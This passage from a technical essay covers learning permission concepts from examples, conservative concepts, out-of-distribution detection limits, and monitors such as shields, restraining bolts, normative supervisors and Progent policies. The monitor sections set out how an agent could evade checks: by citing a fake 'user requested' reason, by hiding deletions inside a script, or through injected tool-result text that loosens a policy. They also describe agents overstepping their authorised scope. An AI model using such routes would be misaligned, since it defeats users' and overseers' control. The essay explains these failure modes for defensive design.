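Another complaint is that some classes have several most specific candidates. Suppose the only candidates are "installers" and "folders created in March", and the user has selected two installers created in March. Both candidates fit the selection and neither contains the other, much as the record "d1 or d2" had two minimal models. An assistant that deletes only what fits both candidates will delete installers created in March, which is safe if either candidate is correct.

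### Learning from approvals alone

A log of the folders a user has selected contains no refusals. This makes it hard to learn from, because a guess that is too broad also fits every later example.

E. Mark Gold studied this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), with languages as the sets to be learned. The learner sees the members of an unknown set one at a time, in a sequence where every member eventually appears, and guesses the set after each one. It succeeds if its guesses settle on the right set. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every set in a class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

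To see why, suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set. We show it the first member of the infinite set repeatedly until it guesses that the set has only that member. Then we add the second member and repeat the two until it guesses exactly those two, and so on. The learner eventually makes each of these guesses because it succeeds on finite sets. But the whole sequence includes every member of the infinite set, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

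Dana Angluin, in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980), identified the classes to which this result does not apply. Every set in such a class has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of the set. The learner also needs a way to list each set's tell-tale. If the only candidates are ranges of whole numbers, a and b are a tell-tale for the range from a to b, since any range that contains both contains everything between them.

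This supports the subset principle from linguistics, which is never to guess a set when a smaller candidate fits the examples. If the user deletes only installers more than a year old and the assistant guesses "installers", every future selection will fit the guess, so none will reveal the mistake. When a guess is too narrow, some future selection will fall outside it and show that it was wrong.

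### How many examples an interval needs

Gold's criterion sets no limit on how many examples the learner may need, but a specifier will want to know how many are enough. Suppose the user deletes folders that nobody has opened for between a and b days. Folders opened more recently are still in use, and those unopened for longer belong in an archive. The learner doesn't know a or b. It is given m folders the user selected for deletion, and it accepts any folder whose number of days unopened falls within the range of those examples.

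Both ends of this range come from real selections, so they lie between a and b, and everything the learner accepts is correct. It can only err by refusing folders near the ends of the true interval.

To limit that mistake, let ε be the share of deletable folders we are willing to see refused, and let δ be the probability we allow for missing that target. Assume that the examples are independent random draws from the deletable folders the assistant will meet, and that the number of days varies continuously. The derivation has four steps:

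1. Mark a strip at the lower end of the true interval that contains a share ε/2 of the deletable folders, and another such strip at the upper end.
2. If at least one example falls in each strip, the learner's range reaches into both, so it refuses at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
3. One example misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/2, so all m miss it with probability (1 − ε/2)ᵐ. The probability that they all miss the lower strip or all miss the upper one is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ᵐ.
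4. Since 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ, this is at most 2e^(−εm/2), which is no more than δ when

m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05 this gives 40 × ln 40 ≈ 147.6, so with 148 examples there is at least a 95% chance that the assistant refuses no more than 5% of the folders it should accept. This number is somewhat higher than necessary because steps 3 and 4 both round up. An exact calculation gives 93 examples.

More features require more examples, but the number stays manageable. If the true concept is a box, with a separate interval for each of d features, the same argument with 2d strips gives (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) examples. For ten features and the same ε and δ, that is 2,397.

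The limit on refusals depends on the examples being typical of the folders that come later, but the guarantee of no wrong acceptances involves no probability, so it holds even for cases that somebody picks to cause trouble. This is valuable for an assistant that chooses its own actions, because a classifier with a 1% average error rate may fail once the assistant tries enough variants, whereas the interval learner would refuse every folder outside the true interval.

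### When the concept is not an interval

Now suppose the user deletes folders unopened for 30 to 90 days, which hold old downloads, and for 300 to 360 days, which hold last year's drafts. The folders in between hold accounts for the current tax year. After one selection from each group, the learner accepts everything between the two selections, including the accounts. If the accounts folders make up 40% of the disk, the assistant will wrongly accept about that much.

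More examples make this slightly worse, since they can only widen the range. The user's selections will never reveal the problem, because they all lie inside the range. One refused folder at 200 days would show that no interval fits, so a specifier should collect some refusals and check the result against them, even though Find-S ignores them.

Changing the feature would also solve the problem. If the feature is the distance between the number of days and 195, both groups lie between 105 and 165 and the accounts lie outside that range, so the true concept is a single interval. The result depends on how someone chose to describe the cases, as it does with the predicates in a logical specification.

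A single wrong label can do similar damage. If the user deletes a folder by mistake after 900 days, the assistant will accept folders of up to 900 days, and no later selection can shrink the range.

### Conservative concepts in AI alignment

The interval learner works because someone knew the right feature and the right class, which nobody knows for concepts such as "safe to eat". Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a looser version of the same idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The aim is to learn a simple concept that classifies as few things as possible as positive.

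In Yudkowsky's introductory example, a learner asks whether various numbers fall under an unknown concept. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. Several concepts fit:

| Concept | Numbers it accepts | Simple? |
|---|---|---|
| odd numbers | infinitely many | yes |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes |
| primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly less so |
| 3, 5, 13 and 19 only | 4 | no |

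An ordinary learner tends to learn the first concept, which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. Pure minimisation gives the fourth. A conservative concept should be one of the middle two, but the examples do not determine how much simplicity to give up for a smaller extension.

Sometimes the examples are evidence for a smaller concept. Suppose somebody draws four numbers at random from the concept, and all four are odd numbers from 3 to 19. Drawing those four numbers is about 950 times more likely if the concept is "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which has 9 members, than if it is "odd numbers below 100", which has 50. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) call this the size principle in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*. But in Yudkowsky's example the learner chose which numbers to ask about, and the only one above 19 was even, so the lack of positive answers above 19 is weak evidence about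 the concept. Preferring a small concept here is a precaution against unknown mistakes, and has to be justified as one.

The main example on Arbital is the burrito problem, in which an advanced AI system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito, nothing makes the simplest concept exclude poison. Adding a burrito that contains botulinum toxin as a negative example may not teach the system to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative concept would exclude all of these, because none of the five good burritos contained anything like them. The designers would then not have to think of every poison in advance.

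The concept must apply to burritos rather than to pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. A planner can also be conservative by choosing methods people normally use. It would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building the burrito with microscopic machines. If only an unusual plan would work, the system could flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it.

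Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, present conservative concepts as one of eight research problems. They imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a new screwdriver. If it used the simplest concept, it might make an extremely tiny one, because tiny ones are cheap to make. The smallest concept covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, and since it cannot copy any of them exactly, it could make none.

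They also explain why some obvious methods may not be enough. A system that looks for the object its classifier scores highest tends to find odd cases that were missing from the training data. Adding those cases to the training data still leaves others for the system to find. Another method trains one network to make objects and a second to tell them from the real examples. The second network may always succeed, for instance because the first cannot obtain exactly the right shade of paint. A third method reduces each object to its most important features and imitates only those, but the network that picks out the features may also go wrong on odd cases.

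A commenter on Arbital proposed using a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and making the object most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as using a conservative concept. He gave the example of a system trained on fresh burritos labelled positive and stale ones labelled negative. It might tell them apart by freshness alone, and the freshest possible object need not be a burrito.

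Another exchange on the Arbital page was about whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid them, so a proposal has to specify how. A later comment offered a formula that weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a penalty for complexity. This does not fully meet the objection, because the formula counts only errors on labelled examples. If no labelled burrito contains ricin, the formula does not penalise a concept for accepting burritos with ricin, however heavily it weights false positives.

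The proposal's supporters had serious doubts about it. Yudkowsky warned that if safety depends on a conservative concept, a powerful system searching within that concept may find the dangerous cases that remain. Suppose one accepted recipe in 10,000 is poisonous. A recipe picked at random is almost certainly safe, but a system that searches all 10,000 for the cheapest will choose the poisonous one if leaving out a safety step makes it the cheapest. Taylor and colleagues, who reported no experiments, were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts are "a natural kind", meaning a category that exists apart from people's intuitions about it.

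### Refusing unfamiliar cases or asking about them

Some practical machine learning methods have a similar aim. A one-class classifier, for example, learns from examples of a single category, then accepts or rejects new cases. Unlike the interval learner, it can leave some training examples outside its boundary, so one mistaken selection at 900 days won't necessarily stretch the boundary.

This lets the designer trade wrong refusals against wrong acceptances. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, trained a one-class classifier on handwritten zeros and tested it on new zeros and other digits.

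| Share of training zeros the classifier could leave out | New zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| up to 50% | 44% | 0% |
| up to 5% | 91% | 7% |

In the earlier example, the user requested 5 of 500 possible actions. At these rates, the looser setting would grant about 4.6 permissions correctly and 35 wrongly, so 88% of the permissions granted would be wrong. The stricter setting would grant about 2.2 correctly and none wrongly. But the test contained only about 1,650 other digits, so the stricter setting's true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 0.2%, which would give the assistant about one wrong permission.

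An abstaining classifier can accept, refuse or abstain, and for the assistant, abstaining means asking the user. C. K. Chow analysed this option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a question has a penalty of 1 for annoying the user, a wrong refusal has a penalty of 5 and a wrong deletion has a penalty of 100. If p is the probability that the user wants the folder deleted, deleting has an expected penalty of 100(1 − p) and refusing has an expected penalty of 5p. The assistant should therefore delete when p is above 0.99, refuse when p is below 0.2, and ask in between.

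An image classifier can be much more accurate on the pictures it labels if it can decline to answer when unsure. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their classifier answered for almost 60% of the pictures, and they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the right label was among its top five guesses for 98% of those. This guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures.

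Chow's rule also requires an accurate p, and Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are notoriously overconfident. They retell a parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better learner would detect that its training photos included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and request a label for one.

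A learner can keep every candidate concept that fits the examples and answer only when all of them agree. If the candidates are "Soviet" and "bright", they disagree about a Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner asks for the correct label. When the true concept is among the candidates, the learner never gives a wrong answer. Each question also eliminates at least one candidate, so with 12 candidates it asks at most 11 questions, whatever order the cases come in. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed a general theory of such learners, which must either answer accurately or report that they do not know.

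Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. Following this definition would resemble acting only on sceptical consequences. But a neural network has far too many candidate concepts to list, and a shorter list may leave out the true one.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these methods would be safer if a system could recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Its measured success depends heavily on the test. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant compared their detector with a standard method, setting both to accept 95% of familiar images. In one test, the standard method also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while theirs accepted 4.3%. But they had tuned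 their detector's settings on unfamiliar images, and designers need a detector because they cannot collect every kind of unfamiliar case.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any method can succeed without such help. The learner sees only familiar inputs in training and later meets a mixture in which a share α is unfamiliar. If R_in is the rate at which a concept wrongly refuses familiar inputs and R_out the rate at which it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones, its overall error is:

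(1 − α)R_in + αR_out

Detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest error that any concept in its class could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

Learning the best rule for which folders to accept is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar folders can look alike. Suppose 20% of familiar folders and 50% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If α is the share of folders that are unfamiliar, accepting the lookalikes gives an error rate of 0.5α, and refusing them gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when a tenth of the folders are unfamiliar, but refusing is better when half of them are. The training data are the same in both situations, so the learner cannot tell from them which option has the lower error.

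Fang and colleagues proved that even when overlap is ruled out, detection is not learnable in general if there is no limit to how many inputs a concept in the class can accept, any given input can count as unfamiliar under some concept, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the class can divide in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally makes a class learnable from positive and negative examples. Intervals meet all three conditions, so the tightest-interval learner's guarantee depends on the assumption that the true concept is an interval.

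Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found similar limits for a measure that needs no cut-off, the probability that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so the problem is not only a badly chosen cut-off. They also studied the case with finitely many possible inputs, one familiar category, and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In that case, if the class of concepts includes "accept everything", detection is learnable only if the class contains every possible concept, except perhaps "refuse everything".

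When the class of candidate concepts is unrestricted, the most specific candidate is just the list of examples. Memorising examples eventually works if the number of possible inputs is finite, because the learner ends up seeing them all, but it may take far too long. If folders are described by 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible folders. If all of them were deletable and equally common, the assistant would need about 3.1 million examples before it had seen 95% of them.

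The theorems do not rule out successful detection in narrower settings. Fang and colleagues concluded that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style, and that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a learner that closely resembles minimisation. The learner considers every situation that could have produced the examples, and accepts an input only if it is familiar in all of them. It therefore never wrongly accepts an input, provided the real situation is among those it considers. How often it wrongly refuses one depends on what else the designer knows. The table shows whether a learner can eventually reach any target error rate, and whether the designer can know in advance how many examples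 that will take.

| What the designer knows | Can a learner reach the target? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | not in general | no |
| They are also at least a known distance apart | yes | only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is an interval | yes | yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex, in two or more dimensions | not in general | no |
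| The same, with the familiar inputs spread smoothly over the region | yes | not in general |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever some concept in the class makes no errors. In the counterexample, the familiar inputs are all the numbers from 0 to 1 except one, and the unfamiliar input is always the missing number. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite set of examples reveals which number is missing. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if half the inputs are unfamiliar, every learner has an error rate of at least 25% in some situation without overlap.

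A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a line, the smallest convex region around the examples is the tightest interval. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would make around them. Suppose 99% of the familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle and 1% lie inside it. A rubber band around any finite number of these points touches the circle only at the examples, so the learner rejects at least 99% of familiar inputs however many examples it is trained on. Boxes avoid this problem because their sides are straight and run in fixed directions, but a designer can use them only with good reason to think that the true concept is a box.

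Practical detectors do better than these results might suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri think this may be because real data and standard tests have convenient properties, and because the tests use average cases rather than the worst ones. When an assistant searches for a folder it can delete, the folders it finds are not average cases, so its designer should test the detector on those folders.

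## Enforcing the rules on a trained agent

Enforcing a permission predicate on a trained agent requires a separate program, called a monitor, that receives each action the agent proposes and carries out only those the rules allow. Training may have taught the agent to respect the user's permissions, but nothing makes it check the rules before it acts.

### One proposed action from start to finish

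Suppose the file assistant is a language model that can affect the disk only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "delete the folder at this path". The user has requested the deletion of d1, and the rules permit requested deletions unless the request is abnormal. The assistant now proposes to delete a folder called Archive. The monitor handles the proposal in five steps:

1. It describes the action in the rule vocabulary. Here it looks up which folder the name Archive refers to, and finds that it is d2.
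2. It collects the facts the rules need, from the request log and from any classifiers, whose errors carry over into the result.
3. It asks whether deleting d2 is permitted in all, some or none of the minimal models.
4. It allows the action if the answer is "all", refuses if it is "none", and asks the user if it is "some".
5. It records the proposal, the facts and the decision.

The log contains only the request for d1, so the monitor refuses. If the user had also written "clear out the old stuff", a classifier might be uncertain whether this covered d2, so the answer would be "some" and the monitor would ask.

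Most of the risk is in the first two steps. If a tool call has a field for the reason and the monitor accepts "the user requested this" as a fact, the agent can grant itself any permission. The facts have to come from a source the agent cannot write to. The description also has to cover everything the action does. A script may delete twenty folders, but the description "run a script" doesn't include those deletions. The specifier can withhold the tool that runs scripts, or put the check in the file system, where each deletion appears separately.

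Facts can also change while the monitor waits for an answer. If another program moves photos into d2 after the user has seen the question, the user's approval is based on the folder's old contents. The monitor should therefore collect the facts again just before it acts.

### Shields

Researchers built monitors like this for reinforcement learning before tool-using language models were common. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one called a shield. It can act before the agent chooses, by giving the agent a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

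In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second can flow out at any time. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it would have to stay open for three seconds, and full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. Opening it would break no rule immediately, but could make breaking one later unavoidable.

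To find such actions, the shield's designers treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. A state of the game combines the progress of the safety rules (such as how long ago the valve moved) with a simplified description of the environment. A program starts with all the states in which no rule is broken. It removes any state from which the environment could force the agent out of the set, and repeats this until nothing more needs removing. Call the remaining set W. In game state g, after observing l, the shield allows these actions:

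{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows if the agent takes action a. For the water tank, the game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield forbids an action only if the action could lead, in some environment that fits the simplified description, to a violation that nothing later would prevent. The shield therefore follows an open policy, forbidding no more than the safety rules require. It would let the file assistant delete d2 unless a safety rule protected that folder.

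The proof assumes that the description of the environment is correct. If the real tank filled faster than the description allows, this would count as a win for the agent in the game, and the shield would no longer guarantee anything. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for such a description their method's main drawback, though they think it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

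The researchers tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. The car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, even though each crash brought a penalty. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, it never crashed, and it learned faster. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without affecting the score. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, so these tests did not include the errors a learned classifier would make.

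When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe action, the designers have to decide how to reward the agent. They can penalise it for proposing the unsafe action, which discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that they stop. They can instead give it the reward that the replacement earned, but then it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

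### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt is designed to change what an agent learns instead of blocking its actions. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from a Star Wars device that limits what a droid can do. The bolt's purpose is to let an authority impose rules on an agent that lacks the concepts the rules use.

The main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position and the locations of people and items, and earns a reward for each delivery. The authority requires it to serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. The robot cannot perceive anyone's age or remember who has had what, but the bolt has its own sensors for each person's identity, age and what they have received.

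The bolt turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine whose current state shows how far the rule has been satisfied. It gives the robot only that state, together with extra reward when the rule is satisfied. The robot's total reward for a step is:

R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

R is the robot's original reward for moving from state s to s′ by action a. The sum adds rᵢ for each rule i whose automaton marks it as satisfied. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy for this combined reward if the robot bases its choices on its own state and the states of the automata. Nobody has to write down how the robot's features relate to the bolt's.

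In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to obey the rules after about a minute. In the video game Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could move and fire had five minutes to learn this, and one that could only move had an hour. The researchers chose time limits long enough that training would always find a policy that met the rules, so we can learn little from these results about how often training would fail with less time.

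In the party example, the guests sat in known places, so the robot could learn where not to take alcohol without learning anything about age. If a child and an adult later swapped seats, the robot might serve the child wine, and the bolt would register the violation only after it had happened. De Giacomo and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee obedience, even after training. To check a finished policy formally, someone would have to describe how the robot's actions affect the bolt's features, which the method was designed to avoid.

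In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) changed the technique so that the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, which say what an agent must do once it has broken another rule.

### Normative supervisors

Shields use temporal logic, which handles time well but has no built-in way to express exceptions or rules that override each other. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) instead uses defeasible deontic logic, in which rules about obligation, permission and prohibition can have exceptions and can override each other.

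They tested their supervisor on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander. Eating a large "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The "vegan" version prohibits eating ghosts.

The agent can only stop or move in one of four directions, so to apply the prohibition, the supervisor needs rules for when an action counts as eating a ghost. Under one of these rules, moving north counts if the ghost is scared and is at most one cell away from the cell to the north. At each turn, the supervisor translates the state of the game into facts, queries a theorem prover and removes the prohibited moves. The trained agent then picks the best remaining move.

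Sometimes every move breaks a rule, for instance when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows the moves with the highest score. The file assistant rarely needs this, because it can usually leave a folder alone.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games in each of six conditions. The "safe" agent had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to eat scared ghosts. The "vegetarian" rule protects only the blue ghost.

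| Agent | Rule | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88 | 1,189 | 2 | 3 |
| Hungry | none | 87 | 1,504 | 89 | 81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89 | 1,193 | 1 | 2 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92 | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94 | 1,414 | 1 | 79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | 87 | 1,336 | 0 | 88 |

The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate in 100 games from 170 to zero without retraining, and the agent won slightly more often. Its score fell, mainly because ghosts are worth points. Changing the rule from vegan to vegetarian also required no retraining.

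An agent with no violations in 100 games could still eat about three ghosts per 100 games on average. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) list about four ghosts eaten per 100 games for the original supervisor under the vegan rule, and about three for their own version.

The supervisor's logs show why some of the failures happened. In one case, Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule did not apply. A file assistant could fail in the same way if deleting one folder made another the only remaining copy. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from four dangerous places in the maze. Violations fell from one to zero in 100 games, but wins also fell from 94 to 87, which could be due to the new rule or to chance.

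Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming, and their version explicitly minimises prohibitions. The candidate solutions are all the ways of marking actions as obligatory or forbidden. Each mark adds a penalty of 1 at the lowest priority level, and omitting a mark that a rule requires adds a penalty at a higher level. The solver minimises the higher-level penalties first, so it keeps the required marks and removes the rest. This resembles ranking Abnormal above Permitted, except that the solver adds up penalties instead of comparing sets. The new version averaged 6.7 seconds under the vegan rule, compared with 10.1 for the original.

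### Permission languages for language-model agents

A language-model agent may have dozens of tools, and each may accept any text as input, so its possible actions are harder to list than Pac-Man's five. Recent permission languages therefore attach conditions to tool calls.

In *Progent* (2025), for example, a developer wraps the agent's tools so that every call goes through a checker, adds some general policies, and has the system create more from the user's request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the policies contain rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. The policies can also specify a fallback for blocked calls, and they can change as the agent works. For the file assistant, a rule might allow the delete tool only when the path is d1's, with "ask the user" as the fallback.

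A policy language with rules that allow calls and rules that forbid them needs a convention for calls that match both kinds of rule or neither. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a call that matches neither would be refused. Progent's tools for checking policies include a type checker and an analyser that looks for overlapping conditions. These can find a malformed rule or two rules that cover the same call, but not a well-formed rule that grants the wrong permission.

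Progent can also have a language model write the policies, with prompts that instruct it to allow only the actions necessary to complete the user's task. This is minimisation stated in English, and it depends on the model's interpretation of "necessary". If the user asks for more disk space, a model might classify deleting d2 as necessary even though compressing videos would free enough space. In the logical version, the rules would have to specify what each task requires, and someone could check them.

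After a tool call, a language model can also decide whether the policy should change in light of the result. This is useful when the user says "pay the bills in this folder", because the agent does not know whom to pay until it has read them. But the result may contain text written by strangers, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a hostile instruction there could lead the model to loosen the policy by mistake. One precaution is to let tool results remove permissions but never add them, so that any new permission needs the user's approval. The agent would then have to ask before paying each new recipient.

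Evaluators of such a system have to measure both how many unauthorised calls it blocks and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, because a checker that refuses every call blocks all violations but is useless. If a policy wrongly refuses 2% of the calls a task needs, and these errors are independent, a 30-call task has a probability of 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of finishing without a wrong refusal. Asking the user about refused calls would save many of the other tasks, but users who are asked too often may start approving calls without reading the questions.

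### Permitted actions that combine badly

Suppose the user lets the assistant read a private file of medical notes and also lets it post to the user's public web page. Each permission is reasonable, but if the assistant reads the notes and then posts a summary of them, it has done something the user never meant to allow.

No permission predicate that applies to single actions can prevent this without also blocking something harmless. Posting and then reading is fine, but reading and then posting may not be, even though both sequences contain the same two actions. A predicate that permits both actions permits both sequences, and one that forbids either action blocks both sequences.

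The rules therefore need a record of what has already happened. In answer set programming, with t for the time step, a specifier could write:

HasPrivate(t + 1) ← Reads(x, t), Private(x)

HasPrivate(t + 1) ← HasPrivate(t)

Permitted(post, t) ← Requested(post), not HasPrivate(t)

The first rule records that the assistant has read something private, and the second keeps that record. Under the third, the assistant may post only if the user has asked for the post and the record is empty. The second rule has no exception clause, so the record, unlike the bullet in the Yale shooting problem, cannot disappear by itself in a minimal model.

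Some of the older systems already kept such records. One shield had to count steps because it let a robot move onto a bomb but not stay there for more than two steps in a row. In one of Hatschka and colleagues' versions of Pac-Man, the orange ghost is protected only until Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. The supervisor then adds the fact that he has eaten one to every later query.

For private data, the record also has to follow copies. If the assistant puts the medical notes into a file called "summary", that file has to count as private too. Software can track exact copies, but it is much harder to tell which of ten files influenced a paragraph that a language model wrote after reading them all. The cautious convention is to treat the paragraph as drawing on everything the model had read. Under that convention, an assistant that reads the user's private calendar every morning could never post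 anything. A separate run of the model that has seen only public material could write the posts instead.

A single agent's record may not be enough either. If one assistant may only read private files and another may only post, neither can publish the notes alone, but they can do it together if the first sends the second a message. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. Suppose a forbidden capability f requires both u₁ and u₂. Write cl(A) for everything an agent can reach from the capabilities in A. Then:

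cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two agents that pass a safety check separately can therefore fail it together. Computing cl means applying the rules until nothing new follows, as in finding a least model. This makes checking a proposed combination fast. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

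Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but not that the combinations are dangerous. Spera works for a company, and a provisional patent covers the method.

Spera's check covers everything a group of agents could ever do, so it would stop a specifier from giving them both capabilities. With a record of past actions, the agents can have both and be blocked only from using them in the harmful order, but every monitor involved has to share the record.

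Even a complete record may reveal a conflict too late to avoid it if the assistant also has duties. Suppose it must post a public status report every evening. Reading the medical notes at noon breaks no rule, but it forces the assistant to break one in the evening, either by posting the report or by missing it. A shield computed from both rules would block the reading at noon, for the same reason that it keeps the valve shut above 93 litres.

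Rules about an agent's own actions also don't cover duties to keep something true. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "see to it that the child stays dry". The agent must do more than avoid pouring water on the child, because it may be about to rain. Likewise, an assistant that must keep the notes private may have to act when somebody else changes the folder's sharing settings.

### Rules and a trained sense of scope

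Developers also try to train agents to stay within what the user has authorised, which can help in cases the rules don't cover. An assistant with a good sense of scope would see that permission to delete d1 probably doesn't extend to stopping the company's backup program, even if the rules don't restrict that tool. The plain-English instruction in *SIGMA* not to extrapolate permissions also relies on the agent's judgement.

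That judgement can fail, and *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* reports such failures in frontier systems. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new agent does not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Whether an external rule helps depends on how the agent leaves its scope. If the agent makes a tool call that no rule permits, a monitor with a closed policy blocks the call, whatever the agent learned in training. A monitor does not help if the specifier granted too much, if the action takes a route the monitor does not check, or if the harm is in the text of the agent's reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent cannot prevent harm in reply text because it checks only tool calls.

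Blocking a call also doesn't change the agent's tendency to propose it. If a developer deploys the same agent with a looser policy, it will do what the stricter policy prevented, as happens when someone removes a shield after training. If the monitor's log shows that an agent proposed 40 forbidden deletions in 1,000 tasks, the developer knows not to rely on the agent's judgement where the rules have gaps. A log with no forbidden proposals is weaker evidence about the agent's judgement, because it covers only the situations the agent has met and the actions the rules can describe.

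## Checking whether learned concepts stay the same, and revising the rules when they change

A rule can come to cover different cases without any change to its wording. Suppose the file assistant may delete temporary folders that hold no personal data, and its developer retrains the classifier for Personal. The new classifier no longer recognises scanned hospital letters as personal data, so the assistant may now delete folders of these letters that it previously had to leave alone.

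A specifier could prevent this if every trained system came with a fixed list of concepts, because the rules could then refer to the same concept in each version. Researchers have tried to extract such lists from neural networks, with mixed results.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

At each stage of processing, a neural network stores its intermediate results as a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the list has 768 numbers. Many activations respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in combinations of activations.

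A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such combinations. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into m scores, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), most of which are zero. The decoder uses the scores to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

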